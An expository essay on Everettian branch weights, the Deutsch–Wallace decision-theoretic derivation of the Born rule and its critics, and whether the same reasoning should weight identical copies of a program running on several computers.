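# Everettian Branch Weight as a Model for Weighting Copies of an Agent

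## Branches, branch weights and copies of a computation

Branch weight comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett III published in 1957. On that interpretation, a measurement with several possible results produces all of them, each in its own branch of reality with its own later version of the experimenter. Every branch has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights match the probabilities that physicists find in the laboratory. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that a rational agent who is about to branch must plan by these weights rather than by counting branches. A computer program can also have several later versions if someone copies it onto a second machine and runs both. Decision theorists disagree about whether the argument against counting also applies to these copies.

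### One measurement

Some particles have a property called spin, for which a detector registers one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement the particle need not be in either condition. Its quantum state can be a superposition, which is a sum of the two conditions with a number in front of each:

√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩

The numbers in front are amplitudes, which in general are complex numbers. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude, so for this particle the probability of "up" is 2/3 and the probability of "down" is 1/3. Sebens and Carroll (2014) work through this case in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*.

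*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace, 2026) explains why the state is not just a record of our ignorance about whether the particle is really up or really down. When a particle can reach the same spot on a screen through either of two slits, the probability of its landing there is generally not the sum of the probabilities for the two routes, because the amplitudes add before they are squared. This is called interference. If the amplitude is 1/2 by one route and −1/2 by the other, each route alone would give a probability of 1/4, but together the amplitudes cancel and the particle never lands there. If the particle took one route and we merely didn't know which, the probabilities would add, so a second route could not make it less likely to land there.

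Now let an experimenter, Alice, measure the particle. If it were definitely up, her detector would read "up" and she would see "up", and the same goes for "down". The Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change, is linear, so whatever happens to each term of a sum on its own also happens to it inside the sum. Alice therefore ends up here:

√(2/3) |particle up, detector reads up, Alice sees up⟩ + √(1/3) |particle down, detector reads down, Alice sees down⟩

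In each term of that sum, Alice sees a single result. Rival approaches add either a physical collapse that removes one of the terms or extra variables that single out one result. The many-worlds interpretation adds neither, so on this view there are now two Alices. Wallace thinks the rivals reproduce only a small part of the successful predictions of quantum mechanics, though he grants that his conclusion is controversial. The comparison with copied programs assumes the many-worlds interpretation.

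Decoherence makes it reasonable to speak of two Alices rather than one Alice in a strange condition. Wallace (2007), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, describes it as a process in which the environment in effect measures a system and keeps a robust record of the result. Air molecules and light scatter differently off a pointer at "up" than off a pointer at "down", and the difference spreads. The cross term that produces interference is multiplied by the overlap between the two environment states, which drops almost to zero. For a realistic detector at room temperature this takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, according to Sebens and Carroll, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds. After that, the "up" and "down" terms each evolve as if the other were absent.

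A branch is a part of the universal quantum state that has separated from the rest in this way and behaves like an ordinary world. "World" here means roughly what it means in Wallace's comparison, "Earth and Mars are different worlds". It is a piece of reality whose parts interact strongly with each other and hardly at all with other worlds. The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, as a share of the total. Alice's "up" branch has weight 2/3 and her "down" branch has weight 1/3. In many-worlds terms, the Born rule is the claim that these weights are the probabilities. Both later Alices are successors of the Alice who switched on the detector. The word "successor" leaves open which of them, if either, is the same person as the earlier Alice.

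The difference between weighing and counting quickly becomes clear if she repeats the measurement. Ten runs produce 1,024 different sequences of results. The sequence with ten downs has weight (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, and the sequence with ten ups has a weight of about 1 in 58. A rule that treated all sequences alike would give both a weight of 1 in 1,024. Saunders (2021) points out in *The Everett Interpretation* that, over a long series, most sequences contain about as many ups as downs, whatever the amplitudes. The equal-weight rule therefore predicts roughly equal numbers of each, but laboratories find two ups for every down.

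That settles which numbers an Everettian has to recover, but not how to interpret them. Saunders reports that everyone who takes the interpretation seriously accepts the weights as part of the physics, but that only some of its defenders call them physical chances. Others deny that there are any chances in the world and treat a weight as a measure of how much an agent cares about a branch, or as a degree of confidence for use in testing theories.

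### A program on two machines

A program can take Alice's place. It runs on one machine, receives pictures from a camera and makes plans. At noon an operator pauses it, writes its entire memory to a second machine and starts both. There are now two copies, where a copy is one physical run of a given computation. They are identical in the sense that they go through the same computational states while they receive the same inputs. At one o'clock the first machine's camera shows a blue room and the second's shows a green one, so their computational states diverge. Both are successors of the program that was running before noon.

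Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, ask what a person should expect to see in a case like the program's. A cloning device duplicates Freya in her sleep, and the duplicates wake in a blue room and a green room. Jones and Müller argue that classical physics gives no probability for the colour she will see. It has a variable for what each duplicate sees, but no single variable for "the colour Freya will see", and an outside observer would not know how to measure one. Any probability of green from 0 to 1 is consistent with everything that such an observer could record.

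They also argue against dismissing the case as science fiction. By the estimates they use, running about ten copies of a simulated human-level mind in parallel would slow the simulation by a factor of not much more than a hundred. Running one such mind on a quantum computer, as some proposed quantum experiments require, would take centuries per second of thought.

Between noon and one o'clock, each copy can reasonably wonder which machine it is running on. Philosophers call a degree of belief about this a self-locating credence. Before noon the program has no such question to wonder about, since it may know the operator's whole schedule. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* lists what an agent awaiting a split might expect: to become both successors, to become one or the other, or to meet with oblivion. It then reports Simon Saunders's argument for "one or the other", which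 applies equally to classical and quantum splits. Sebens and Carroll hold instead that an agent who knows the full state before the split has nothing to be uncertain of. They place the uncertainty in the brief interval after the branches have separated and before Alice has registered the result.

These questions about the word "I" matter to engineers as well as philosophers. An agent that learns by comparing physical descriptions of the world with its camera input has to find itself in a description to make the comparison. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay on artificial reasoners, calls this an open problem, because the leading formal models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. If the description contains several runs of the agent, the agent has to do more than find one of them.

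Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about what an operator did with a hundred copies of it. Under the first, ninety-nine copies saw blue and one saw green. The second reverses these numbers. The agent sees green. Both hypotheses imply with certainty that some copy sees green, so unless the agent weights the copies, its observation is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other. If it weights them equally, the observation favours the second hypothesis by ninety-nine to one.

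Cosmologists have met the same gap, because a large enough universe may contain many duplicates of any observer. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) considers a universe with N copies of our data and gives the copy at location A a probability ξ_A of being us. The probability of seeing green is then the sum of ξ_A over all the copies that see green. The physical theory, including quantum theory, does not fix these numbers, so they are a further assumption. According to *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), observation can test only the theory and the assumption together. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) takes all the copies to be equally likely. This is a natural choice, and for the program at noon it gives blue a probability of one half. But a rule that gave the older machine more weight would yield a different probability, and inspecting the two machines would not refute it.

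### Three jobs for a weight

So far, we have used the weight only to determine what an agent should expect. People have also proposed using it to determine how much an agent should care about each of its successors when planning, and how much each copy's welfare counts morally. These uses are easy to confuse because in ordinary life an agent has only one successor, so there is no need to tell them apart.

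Credence and care can differ in a variant of the case where the program can suffer. After noon, the copy on the first machine will continue the program's work, while the copy on the second will receive an hour of distressing input and then be erased by the operator. If the two copies get equal credence, the program should expect distress with probability one half. Before noon, the program must also decide how to divide a stock of comforts between its successors. It may care more about the one that continues its projects, much as a person may care more about next month than about extreme old age. That attitude may be defensible or bad, but it is consistent with a probability of one half and involves no mistake about the odds.

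The operator, by contrast, wants to know how bad the hour on the second machine is. It would be odd to answer "half as bad as an hour of distress", because somebody on that machine has the whole hour. Moral totals also don't have to add up to one, as expectations do. If every copy will receive the distressing input, the program should expect distress for certain, and a thousand extra machines cannot raise that expectation. Whether they make matters a thousand times worse is an ethical question that can't be settled by working out what the program should expect.

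Branches raise the same problem. Suppose that somebody hurts Alice if the result is "down", and that this branch has an Everettian weight of 1/3. On a view that *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) attributes to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the weight measures how much it is rational for Alice to care about what happens in that branch. The paper asks what could justify caring less. If there is only one world, we can discount harm to an unlikely victim because he probably does not exist, but that reason does not apply to the Alice in the "down" branch, who exists and feels real pain whatever the branch's weight.

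This does not prove that care cannot follow weight. Deutsch and Wallace argue that it must, from premises about rational preference. But their argument is about what an agent should prefer, and would need another premise to show how much the hurt Alice's pain matters to a bystander. Sebens and Carroll derive the same 2/3 and 1/3 as self-locating credences, from a principle about which facts are relevant to belief. A reader could accept either derivation and reject the other.

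### What machines have and branches lack

The story about Alice was simplified to two branches. On the standard view, there is no definite number of branches, because the count depends on how finely a description divides up the large-scale facts. Wallace notes that a description with 100 branches can be replaced by a finer one with 10,000, with no reason to expect even the ratios between kinds of branch to stay the same. He concludes that there is not even an approximate fact about how many branches there are. Saunders makes the same point using the laboratory, where thermal fluctuations and scattered light constantly cause branching in countless ways while the detector goes from "ready" to "up". However finely one divides the part of the state in which Alice sees "up", though, the weights of the pieces still add up to 2/3.

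The two machines, by contrast, can be counted, although some philosophers doubt that the number of copies is always sharp. But the machines don't have separate amplitudes. Both are in the same branch, so its weight applies equally to both and cannot favour one over the other. Counting seems the obvious alternative. *One world versus many* (2009) imagines simulated people in a world where each event leads to three simulations with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1. The inhabitants cannot detect this difference in number and picture one branch for each outcome. The paper calls it "arguably natural" to count the simulations, which gives the outcomes weights of 3/4 and 1/4, but adds that this weighting would be justified only if one could show, perhaps by an appeal to symmetry, that every simulation is equally important.

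Branches have weights, but there is no definite number of them. Machines seem to be countable and to lack weights. Deutsch and Wallace conclude that a rational agent must not count its branches. Their argument may depend on amplitudes and on the lack of a definite branch count, or it may also rule out counting machines by the program.

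## Why Deutsch and Wallace weight branches instead of counting them

An Everettian can learn from laboratory frequencies which numbers to use, but the frequencies don't explain why Alice, who knows that she is about to have two successors, should plan by those numbers. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to derive the answer from conditions on rational choice. His agent believes all of quantum mechanics except the Born rule, and she has to decide which bets on measurements to accept. He argues that if her preferences meet a few conditions that do not mention probability, she will bet exactly as if each outcome had its Born-rule probability. He takes this to be all it means to say that an outcome has that probability. He grants that he assumes, without proof, that ordinary standards of rational choice still apply in a quantum world.

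### Deutsch's bets

Deutsch defines the value of a bet as the fixed payment that the agent would find equally good. He uses three rules about values. First, two payments together are worth the sum of their separate values. This is only roughly true of money, but pounds will do for illustration. Second, taking the other side of a bet, so that every gain becomes an equal loss, is worth minus the original value. Third, replacing part of a bet with something of the same value doesn't change the value of the whole.

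Alice holds a bet on a particle that has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". The bet pays her £10 on "up" and nothing on "down", and has value v. The banker on the other side loses £10 on "up", so the banker's position is worth −v. If the banker also receives a fixed £10, the banker breaks even on "up" and gains £10 on "down", and the position is worth 10 − v. This is Alice's bet with "up" and "down" exchanged. Deutsch treats the two as the same game, so v = 10 − v, and the bet is worth £5. He calls this the pivotal result of the paper and extends it to any number of equal amplitudes, where the bet is worth the average of its payoffs.

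Alice's original particle has amplitudes √(2/3) for "up" and √(1/3) for "down". Suppose again that "up" pays £10 and "down" pays nothing. Deutsch adds a side bet. If the result is "up", Alice makes a further measurement with two equal-amplitude results, winning £1 on one and losing £1 on the other. By the rule for equal amplitudes, this side bet is worth nothing, so adding it doesn't change the total value. The further measurement splits the "up" amplitude into two parts of √(1/3) each, the same as the amplitude for "down". The three possible payoffs, £11, £9 and £0, therefore have equal amplitudes, and the bet is worth a third of their £20 total. This is about £6.67, or 2/3 of £10, as the Born rule requires. For weights that aren't rational numbers, Deutsch shows that the bet's value lies between the values of slightly better and slightly worse bets with rational weights.

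This derivation involves some counting, but only of pieces with equal amplitude. Saunders has since built a new counting rule on this idea.

### The hidden premise

In the bet with equal amplitudes, Alice wins on "up", and after the exchange she would win on "down". Deutsch's argument requires these two bets to have the same value. Barnum, Caves and colleagues point out in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that he labels each outcome by its payoff, so his notation gives both bets the same name. Nothing he has established by then makes their values equal. If "up" always happened, Alice's bet would be worth £10 and the exchanged bet nothing, and the two values would still add up to £10, which is all that his rules require.

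Another example from Barnum and colleagues shows that the same algebra can produce the counting rule. At this stage of the argument, no one has yet shown that the amplitudes matter to a bettor. So if we may exchange the outcomes when the amplitudes are equal, we have no reason yet not to exchange them when the amplitudes are √(2/3) and √(1/3). Doing so gives v = 10 − v, and hence £5 for Alice's original particle too. In general, a bet would be worth the plain average over all outcomes with non-zero amplitude, which is the counting rule.

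Barnum and colleagues also argue that Deutsch's conditions on preference bring in probability from the start. Classical decision theory proves that an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and otherwise orderly acts as if she were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. But the theorem doesn't determine what those probabilities should be. Wallace (2009) observes in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* that it permits someone to give "heads" a probability of 99/100 on a coin that looks fair. Most decision theorists simply postulate that people should match their degrees of belief to known objective chances. An Everettian who could prove that an agent's probabilities should match the branch weights would have a result that classical decision theory lacks.

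Barnum and colleagues prefer to start from Gleason's theorem. It assumes that measurement outcomes have probabilities, and that an outcome's probability depends on its own quantum state and not on what the other possible outcomes are. For systems with more than two independent states, the Born rule follows. The derivation is clean, but it gives little reason not to count branches, because counting makes an outcome's probability depend on how many others there are, which the theorem rules out by assumption.

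Deutsch needed a premise now called measurement neutrality. It requires an agent to be indifferent between two bets that measure the same quantity on the same quantum state for the same payoffs, however the measuring device works. Greaves's *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003) shows that this seemingly harmless premise conflicts with counting branches. Alice can measure her particle directly, which in a simplified picture gives one "up" branch and one "down" branch. Or she can couple it to a second system with three distinguishable results and read two of them as "up". Both are correct measurements of the same particle, but the first leaves half of her successors seeing "up" and the second leaves two thirds. Requiring her to ignore this difference therefore assumes that the counting rule is wrong.

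Greaves defends Deutsch against the example in which "up" always happens. In the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement is a physical process like any other, and we can often describe the same process mathematically in several ways. Greaves, like Wallace, argues that the rule in that example fails because it depends on the description rather than the process. This argument doesn't rule out counting branches, at least while we pretend that branches have a definite number.

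### Wallace's axioms

Wallace aims to prove measurement neutrality from premises that are easier to defend individually. He treats preparing a particle, measuring it and paying out as a single act, since quantum mechanics can represent all three steps by one transformation of the state. A reward includes everything about an outcome that the agent cares about. If Alice wins a million pounds and doesn't mind what colour the cheque is, a blue cheque and a green one are the same reward.

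Four of the axioms describe the choices open to her and six restrict her preferences.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reward availability | Whatever her situation, Alice can choose an act that gives all her successors a given reward. |
| Branching availability | She can choose an act that produces branches with any weights she likes, provided they add up to 1. |
| Erasure | If two states carry the same reward, there are acts that turn both into one and the same state. |
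| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts sufficiently close to it. |
| Ordering | Her preferences are transitive and rank every pair of acts, with ties allowed. |
| Diachronic consistency | If each of her successors will prefer one way of going on to another, she prefers the plan in which they go on that way. |
| Microstate indifference | She doesn't care about microscopic details within a given large-scale state. |
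| Branching indifference | She doesn't care whether she branches when no successor's reward changes. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce. |
| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, very small changes to the acts don't reverse this. |

Wallace defends diachronic consistency by pointing out that action takes time. Alice cannot carry out a plan if her later self, who has to finish it, regularly wants something else. People do sometimes disagree with their later selves, as when someone asks a friend to stop him ordering a third glass of wine. We treat such cases as conflicts, and can live with them because they are local exceptions. But an Everettian agent branches at least trillions of times a second, by Wallace's rough figure (he adds that any count is arbitrary), and if she disagreed with her successors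 each time, she could not act at all.

This defence depends on branching happening everywhere. Wallace accepts that if branching were an isolated event, Alice might reasonably stop seeing her successors as herself. It is arguably callous to make a copy of oneself, send him off to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop him from shirking it, but Wallace does not think it irrational. He adds in a note that the story is plausible only because what the copy does can affect the original. Successors on different branches cannot affect each other in this way.

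Wallace gives two reasons for branching indifference. First, branching happens constantly and nobody can control it, so a person who cared about it could not act on the preference. Second, any definite number of branches is a feature of the mathematical model, not of the world. A sceptic may answer that the rational strategy could be one that nobody can carry out. Wallace replies that, by that standard, the rational strategy for a trader would be to buy only shares that are about to go up, which no trader can identify in advance.

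### The proof for equal and unequal weights

The central step is to show that two acts are equally good whenever they give the same total weight to each reward. Wallace calls this the equivalence lemma. Take a particle with equal amplitudes first. In act A Alice gets a prize on "up", and in act B she gets it on "down". The acts leave these states:

A: √(1/2) |up⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩|no prize⟩

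B: √(1/2) |up⟩|no prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩|prize⟩

They are different states, because in A the prize goes with a record of "up" and in B with a record of "down". Now let every successor destroy her record of the result, for instance by throwing away the particle and the detector without noting what it read. Write |0⟩ for what remains where there is a prize and |0′⟩ for what remains where there is none. Both acts now end in the same state:

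√(1/2) |0⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/2) |0′⟩|no prize⟩

Erasing the record changes nobody's reward, so by branching indifference each successor is indifferent to erasing it. (The proof needs this axiom here because the erasure might itself cause some branching.) By diachronic consistency, Alice is indifferent in advance between A and A followed by erasure, and between B and B followed by erasure. The two acts with erasure produce the same physical state, so by state supervenience she is indifferent between them. Since preferences are transitive, she must be indifferent between A and B.

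Barnum and colleagues pointed out that Deutsch had assumed this exchange. Wallace's derivation also shows why the exchange fails when the amplitudes differ in size. With amplitudes of √(2/3) and √(1/3), erasure after A leaves the larger amplitude on the branch with the prize, while erasure after B leaves it on the branch without one. The final states differ, so state supervenience no longer applies, and the algebra that led to £5 for Alice's original particle can't be used.

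For that particle, let act C give the prize on "up". Compare it with act D, which uses a particle with three possible results of equal amplitude and gives the prize on two of them:

C: √(2/3) |up⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩|no prize⟩

D: √(1/3) |1⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |2⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |3⟩|no prize⟩

Suppose that the successor who wins in C makes one more measurement, with two equal-amplitude results X and Y, and that nothing depends on it. Each result gets an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2), which is √(1/3). So C has become:

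√(1/3) |X⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |Y⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩|no prize⟩

The winner keeps her prize whether or not she makes this measurement, so she is indifferent to it, and Alice must be indifferent in advance between C with it and C without it. If the records are then erased, as before, the result is indistinguishable from D, so Alice must value C as much as D. The three branches in D are interchangeable by the argument for equal amplitudes, and two of them carry the prize. The "up" branch of weight 2/3 must therefore count as much as two branches of weight 1/3, because a measurement that doesn't affect the prize can turn it into two such branches.

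Wallace proves the lemma for any acts with finitely many rewards by splitting branches until the pieces match. Measurement neutrality follows, because two devices that measure the same quantity give the same weight to each reward.

Wallace thinks that the language of decision theory makes the argument rigorous but that its core is symmetry, much as the symmetry of a die suggests equal chances for its faces. An ordinary die lands on only one face, so something in its starting conditions must break the symmetry, and we then need a further assumption about how likely the various starting conditions are. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs and nothing breaks the symmetry. He writes that he knows of no analogue of his result outside a branching universe.

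### How the weights produce utilities

So far Alice knows only which acts are equally good, not which are better. If she ignored a branch of weight 1/10, then by the equivalence lemma she would have to ignore every branch of weight 1/10. Her whole future can consist of ten such branches, so she would care about nothing. If she prefers some reward to another, therefore, every branch with positive weight must matter to her. If two acts offer the same good and bad rewards, but one gives more weight to the good reward, the acts differ, in effect, only in a part of her future where that one does better. She cannot ignore that part, so she prefers that act.

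Suppose the best reward on offer is a holiday, with utility 1, and the worst is nothing, with utility 0. If Alice is indifferent between getting a dinner for certain and an act that gives her the holiday on a branch of weight 1/4 and nothing elsewhere, then the dinner has utility 1/4.

Another act might give Alice dinner with weight 1/2, the holiday with weight 1/4 and nothing with weight 1/4. Her successor who is about to have dinner would be equally happy with the act that gives the holiday with weight 1/4, so by diachronic consistency Alice can make that replacement in advance. She then gets the holiday with total weight 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 3/8, and nothing with weight 5/8. The expected utility of the original act, computed from the branch weights, is also 3/8. The same replacement works for any act with finitely many rewards, so Alice prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility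 by branch weight, which is Wallace's theorem.

The weights helped to define the utilities, which may seem suspicious, but chances do the same in classical decision theory. There, calling one reward twice as good as another means that an even chance of the better one is as good as the other for certain. By the theorem, a single set of utilities, used together with the weights, will fit all of Alice's preferences. Another agent may like dinners more and holidays less, but she has to use the same weights. The continuity axiom has a small role. It excludes rewards that are infinitely better or worse than others and lets the theorem cover acts with infinitely many rewards. Wallace invokes it against Huw Price's suggestion that no benefit to some successors could justify another's suffering.

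### Two arguments against counting

An opponent of the counting rule could rely on the theorem alone, but Wallace also gives two direct arguments against the rule, one from physics and one from planning.

According to the argument from physics, branches have no definite number, since a finer description can turn 100 branches into 10,000. Greaves gives three reasons for this. First, decoherence only approximately picks out the quantities that define branches, and a slightly different choice can greatly change the number of branches while hardly affecting the total weight of those with a given reward. Second, the fineness of the description is partly a matter of choice. If it is too coarse, a single branch will contain several different large-scale situations, and if it is too fine, the branches will interfere with each other, but nothing makes one level between these limits the correct one.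 Third, much branching depends on position, which varies continuously, so there need not be separate splits to count.

Wallace also notes in his 2026 chapter that branches eventually stop being independent as we describe them in ever finer detail, but there is no sharp point where this happens, so we cannot settle the matter by counting the finest branches.

This argument against counting also rules out a rule Greaves considers, in which Alice squares each branch weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two branches of weight 2/3 and 1/3, the squares are 4/9 and 1/9, so "up" gets 4/5. If we instead describe the "up" branch as two branches of weight 1/3 each, all three squares are 1/9, so "up" gets 2/3. The rule gives different answers for the same physical state, depending on how finely we describe it. Ordinary branch weights give "up" 2/3 under either description.

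We can state the argument from planning as if the number of branches were definite. Alice makes a two-outcome measurement, and "up" brings a reward of utility r. One of her two successors gets it, so by the counting rule the bet is worth r/2. Suppose the rewarded successor will then make another two-outcome measurement, with no further reward at stake. There will be three branches, two of them with the reward, so the counting rule makes the bet worth 2r/3. But the rewarded successor keeps r whether or not she makes the second measurement, so she doesn't care whether she makes it, and by diachronic consistency Alice shouldn't care either.

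If r is £60, the idle measurement raises the bet's value to Alice from £30 to £40, so she should be willing to pay up to £10 now to ensure the measurement happens. If the unrewarded successor makes an idle measurement instead, the bet's value falls to £20, so Alice has reason to prevent it. If the winner made enough idle measurements that 99 of Alice's 100 successors held the reward, the bet would be worth £59.40, even though none of them would be better off than the single winner was. Wallace finds the same conflict in a rule David Albert jokingly proposed, under which Alice cares more about her fatter successors.

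The planning argument does not assume that branches have no definite number, so it could also apply to things that do have one. But it requires branching indifference, which Wallace defends on the grounds that branching is uncontrollable, never stops, and produces no definite number of branches. If someone could count the branches and decide when to branch, those grounds would no longer apply, and we would need another reason for indifference. The natural one is that the rewarded successor would say she doesn't mind the extra measurement. This is a good reason, but it concerns only what she wants for herself, so it won't be decisive for someone who thinks two happy successors are better than one.

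### Greaves's degrees of care

If Alice does plan by the weights, it isn't obvious what they measure, since she knows that both results will occur. Like Sebens and Carroll, Greaves denies that Alice is uncertain of anything before the measurement. To be uncertain, she would have to be ignorant of some fact. She knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", and that each is related to her as a person's future self normally is. There is no further fact about which of them she will really be. Greaves notes that quantum mechanics makes this point urgent, but it would hold equally if surgeons divided Alice's brain between two bodies.

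Greaves therefore reads the weights as degrees of care. She follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is that some later person has the right mental and causal connections to oneself. If two later people have these connections to Alice, she has reason to care about both. But Parfit's view doesn't settle how she should trade the interests of one against those of the other.

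Greaves illustrates the problem with a form that the agent can sign before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor gets anything. Assuming the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, she should sign only if she cares more about the "down" successor. Alice's particle has weights of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down", so she should not sign.

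Greaves conjectures that these degrees of care also explain how experiments can support quantum mechanics when every result occurs somewhere. If Alice cares about her "up" successors to degree 2/3, she will accept the same odds as someone who gives "up" a probability of 2/3. If she then revises her confidence in the theory by a rule other than the standard one for learning from probable evidence, a bookmaker who knows her rule can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that will lose her money on every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who refuses to revise her confidence at all.

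If the weights measure how much an Everettian should care about each of her successors, then counting the successors is less obviously foolish, because each one is a real person. Greaves concludes that measurement neutrality then lacks independent support, and that Deutsch's proof cannot persuade someone who rejects its conclusion. She would accept as a basic principle of rationality that an Everettian should care about her successors in proportion to their weights. We already accept without proof that a person should care about whoever will be connected to her in the right way in ten years. Greaves also thinks it supports the principle that nobody has found a plausible rival that gives definite advice. She firmly rejects the counting rule because there is no such thing as the number of branches, so her objection would not apply to successors that someone could count.

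### Objections to the axioms

Wallace assumes in his axioms that we can already divide the quantum state into branches. Decoherence provides this division by reducing interference until its amplitude is small enough to neglect. Greaves credits Wallace with the worry that interference may be common among large-scale branches with extremely low amplitudes. To ignore those branches, we need a reason to treat low amplitude as unimportant, which is close to what the proof was supposed to establish. If this difficulty is real, it threatens any view that uses decoherence to define branches. Branch-counters face it too, since they must either count the low-amplitude branches equally with the others or explain why they exclude them.

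Adam Elga suggested a different kind of counterexample. A student prefers physics to history but likes both, and would be happiest if one successor studied each. No weighted average of the two subjects' values can exceed the value of physics alone, so her preference seems to violate the theorem without being unreasonable. Wallace replies that it depends on what the successor studying history then prefers. If she would rather switch to physics, the original plan violates diachronic consistency. If she would rather stay, then history chosen in this way is worth more to her than physics and counts as a different reward from plain history. The reply works, but an agent who drew such distinctions everywhere would never face the same reward twice, and no decision theory could then assign her probabilities. Wallace points out that classical decision theory has the same weakness.

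Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, criticizes the axiom of state supervenience. The axiom says that if the acts open to Alice in one situation lead to exactly the same final states as the acts open to her in another, she must rank them the same way in both. Wallace briefly defends it by saying that an agent's preferences depend on the actual physical state of her branch. Jansson replies that this is true of the state Alice is in when she has the preferences, before she acts. That state differs between the two situations, so her preferences could differ too. Adding that the theory is deterministic doesn't help, because different acts can lead from different initial states to the same final state.

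So the axiom needs the further premise that a rational agent cares only about final states. Wallace supports this premise in the same way as he supports branching indifference. He argues that below a certain scale there is no real fact about how the branches formed, so Alice can't coherently care about it. This answers the objection that an agent might care how a final state came about, but Jansson raises a different one. She claims that nobody can justify the premise without already assuming something about what probabilities are in the many-worlds interpretation. An argument that made such an assumption could not derive the Born rule from premises free of probability.

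If she is right, her objection threatens Wallace's positive case for the Born rule. He uses state supervenience to show that the two equal-amplitude bets are equally good, and to exclude an agent who follows the Born rule for some quantum state other than the real one. But the comparison between r/2 and 2r/3 needs only branching indifference and diachronic consistency, so even without state supervenience, Alice might be free to choose other weights but would still be unjustified in counting branches. A defender of counting has to reject one of those two axioms. Jansson cites Foad Dizadji-Bahmani as a philosopher who does this by challenging branching indifference.

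## The view that the argument carries over to identical computers

Little in Deutsch's derivation is specific to quantum mechanics. It requires an agent whose successors get different payments and a way to divide those successors into equal parts. Computers running the same program meet both requirements without amplitudes. On the view that his argument carries over, a program running on several machines should weight them by the same reasoning that leads Alice to weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

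Suppose twelve computers run one program on the same inputs, so twelve copies are in the same computational state. Each machine has an account from which its program can buy things it wants. An operator announces which machines will receive one sum and which will receive another. Every copy knows the whole list, but none knows which machine it is running on, because that knowledge would put it in a different state from the others. Machines that get the same sum get it at the same moment and in the same way, so they stay identical.

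We call such an arrangement a game. Its value is the fixed sum that, if paid to every machine, the program would find as good as the game. Deutsch wrote only about quantum measurements, so applying his rules to these values extends his argument and needs its own defence.

### From six and six to eight and four

In the first game, six machines get a sum a and the other six get b, and the game's value is V(a, b). Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, names the rules that Deutsch uses, and two of them apply here directly. Under weak additivity, raising every payment by some amount raises the value by the same amount. Under the zero-sum rule, turning every gain into an equal loss reverses the sign of the value. Wallace supports the second rule by imagining a banker with the same preferences as the player, so that if one wants to play, the other must want not to. Twelve more machines running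 the same program would serve as this banker.

The third rule is symmetry, which means that it doesn't matter which six machines get a and which six get b. Now subtract a + b from every payment. The machines that had a now get −b, and the machines that had b now get −a:

V(−b, −a) = V(a, b) − (a + b), by weak additivity

V(−b, −a) = −V(b, a), by the zero-sum rule

V(b, a) = V(a, b), by symmetry

It follows that −V(a, b) = V(a, b) − (a + b), so V(a, b) = (a + b)/2. If six machines get £10 and six get nothing, the game is worth £5.

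In the next game, four groups of three machines get a, b, c and d. A simpler game, in which six machines get (a + b)/2 and six get (c + d)/2, is worth (a + b + c + d)/4 by the first result. The first six are still identical to each other, and for them a game in which three get a and three get b is worth (a + b)/2. By substitution, Deutsch's rule that parts of equal value can replace each other, the operator can give them that game instead of the payment, and can do the same for the other six with c and d. The four-way game is therefore worth the average of its four payments.

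Three groups of four need a separate step. In his version of the proof, Wallace skips thirds, because repeated halving of a quantum state gives weights as close to 1/3 as he likes. Twelve machines don't allow that, but Deutsch's original proof has a step that does the job. Let w be the value of a game with three equal groups and payments a, b and c. Now take the four-way game and set its fourth payment to w. Nine machines are then playing a three-way game worth w, and the other three simply get w. Everybody has something worth w, so by substitution the whole game is worth w. By the four-way result it is also worth the average of its payments:

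(a + b + c + w)/4 = w, so w = (a + b + c)/3

This step has a small gap, because the nine machines play in groups of three but the game to be valued has groups of four. We could assume that only the proportions matter, but it is safer to imagine sixteen machines, of which twelve play in groups of four while the other four get w. The same equation then follows.

In the last game, eight machines get a and four get b. Add a side bet among the eight, in which four gain an extra sum y and four lose y. By the first result the side bet is worth nothing to them, so by substitution it doesn't change the value of the game. The payments are now a + y, a − y and b, each to four machines, and by the three-way result the value is

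(a + y + a − y + b)/3 = (2a + b)/3

If eight machines get £10 and four get nothing, the payments have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, just as they do for Alice's particle. The game is worth about £6.67, so the program should prefer it to the £5 game, in which six machines get £10. Anyone who thinks that identical copies add nothing has to reject one of the rules, since on that view eight copies getting £10 are worth no more than six.

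Araújo (2018), in *Probability in two deterministic universes*, derives the same result without substitution. This second derivation uses a stronger form of additivity, under which two lists of payments received together are worth the sum of their separate values. In the example of the twelve machines, repeatedly shifting the list of payments along by one machine gives twelve lists, including the original. Across all twelve, every machine gets £10 eight times, or £80 in total. A game that pays every machine £80 is worth £80. By symmetry the twelve lists have equal values, so each is worth £80/12, or about £6.67.

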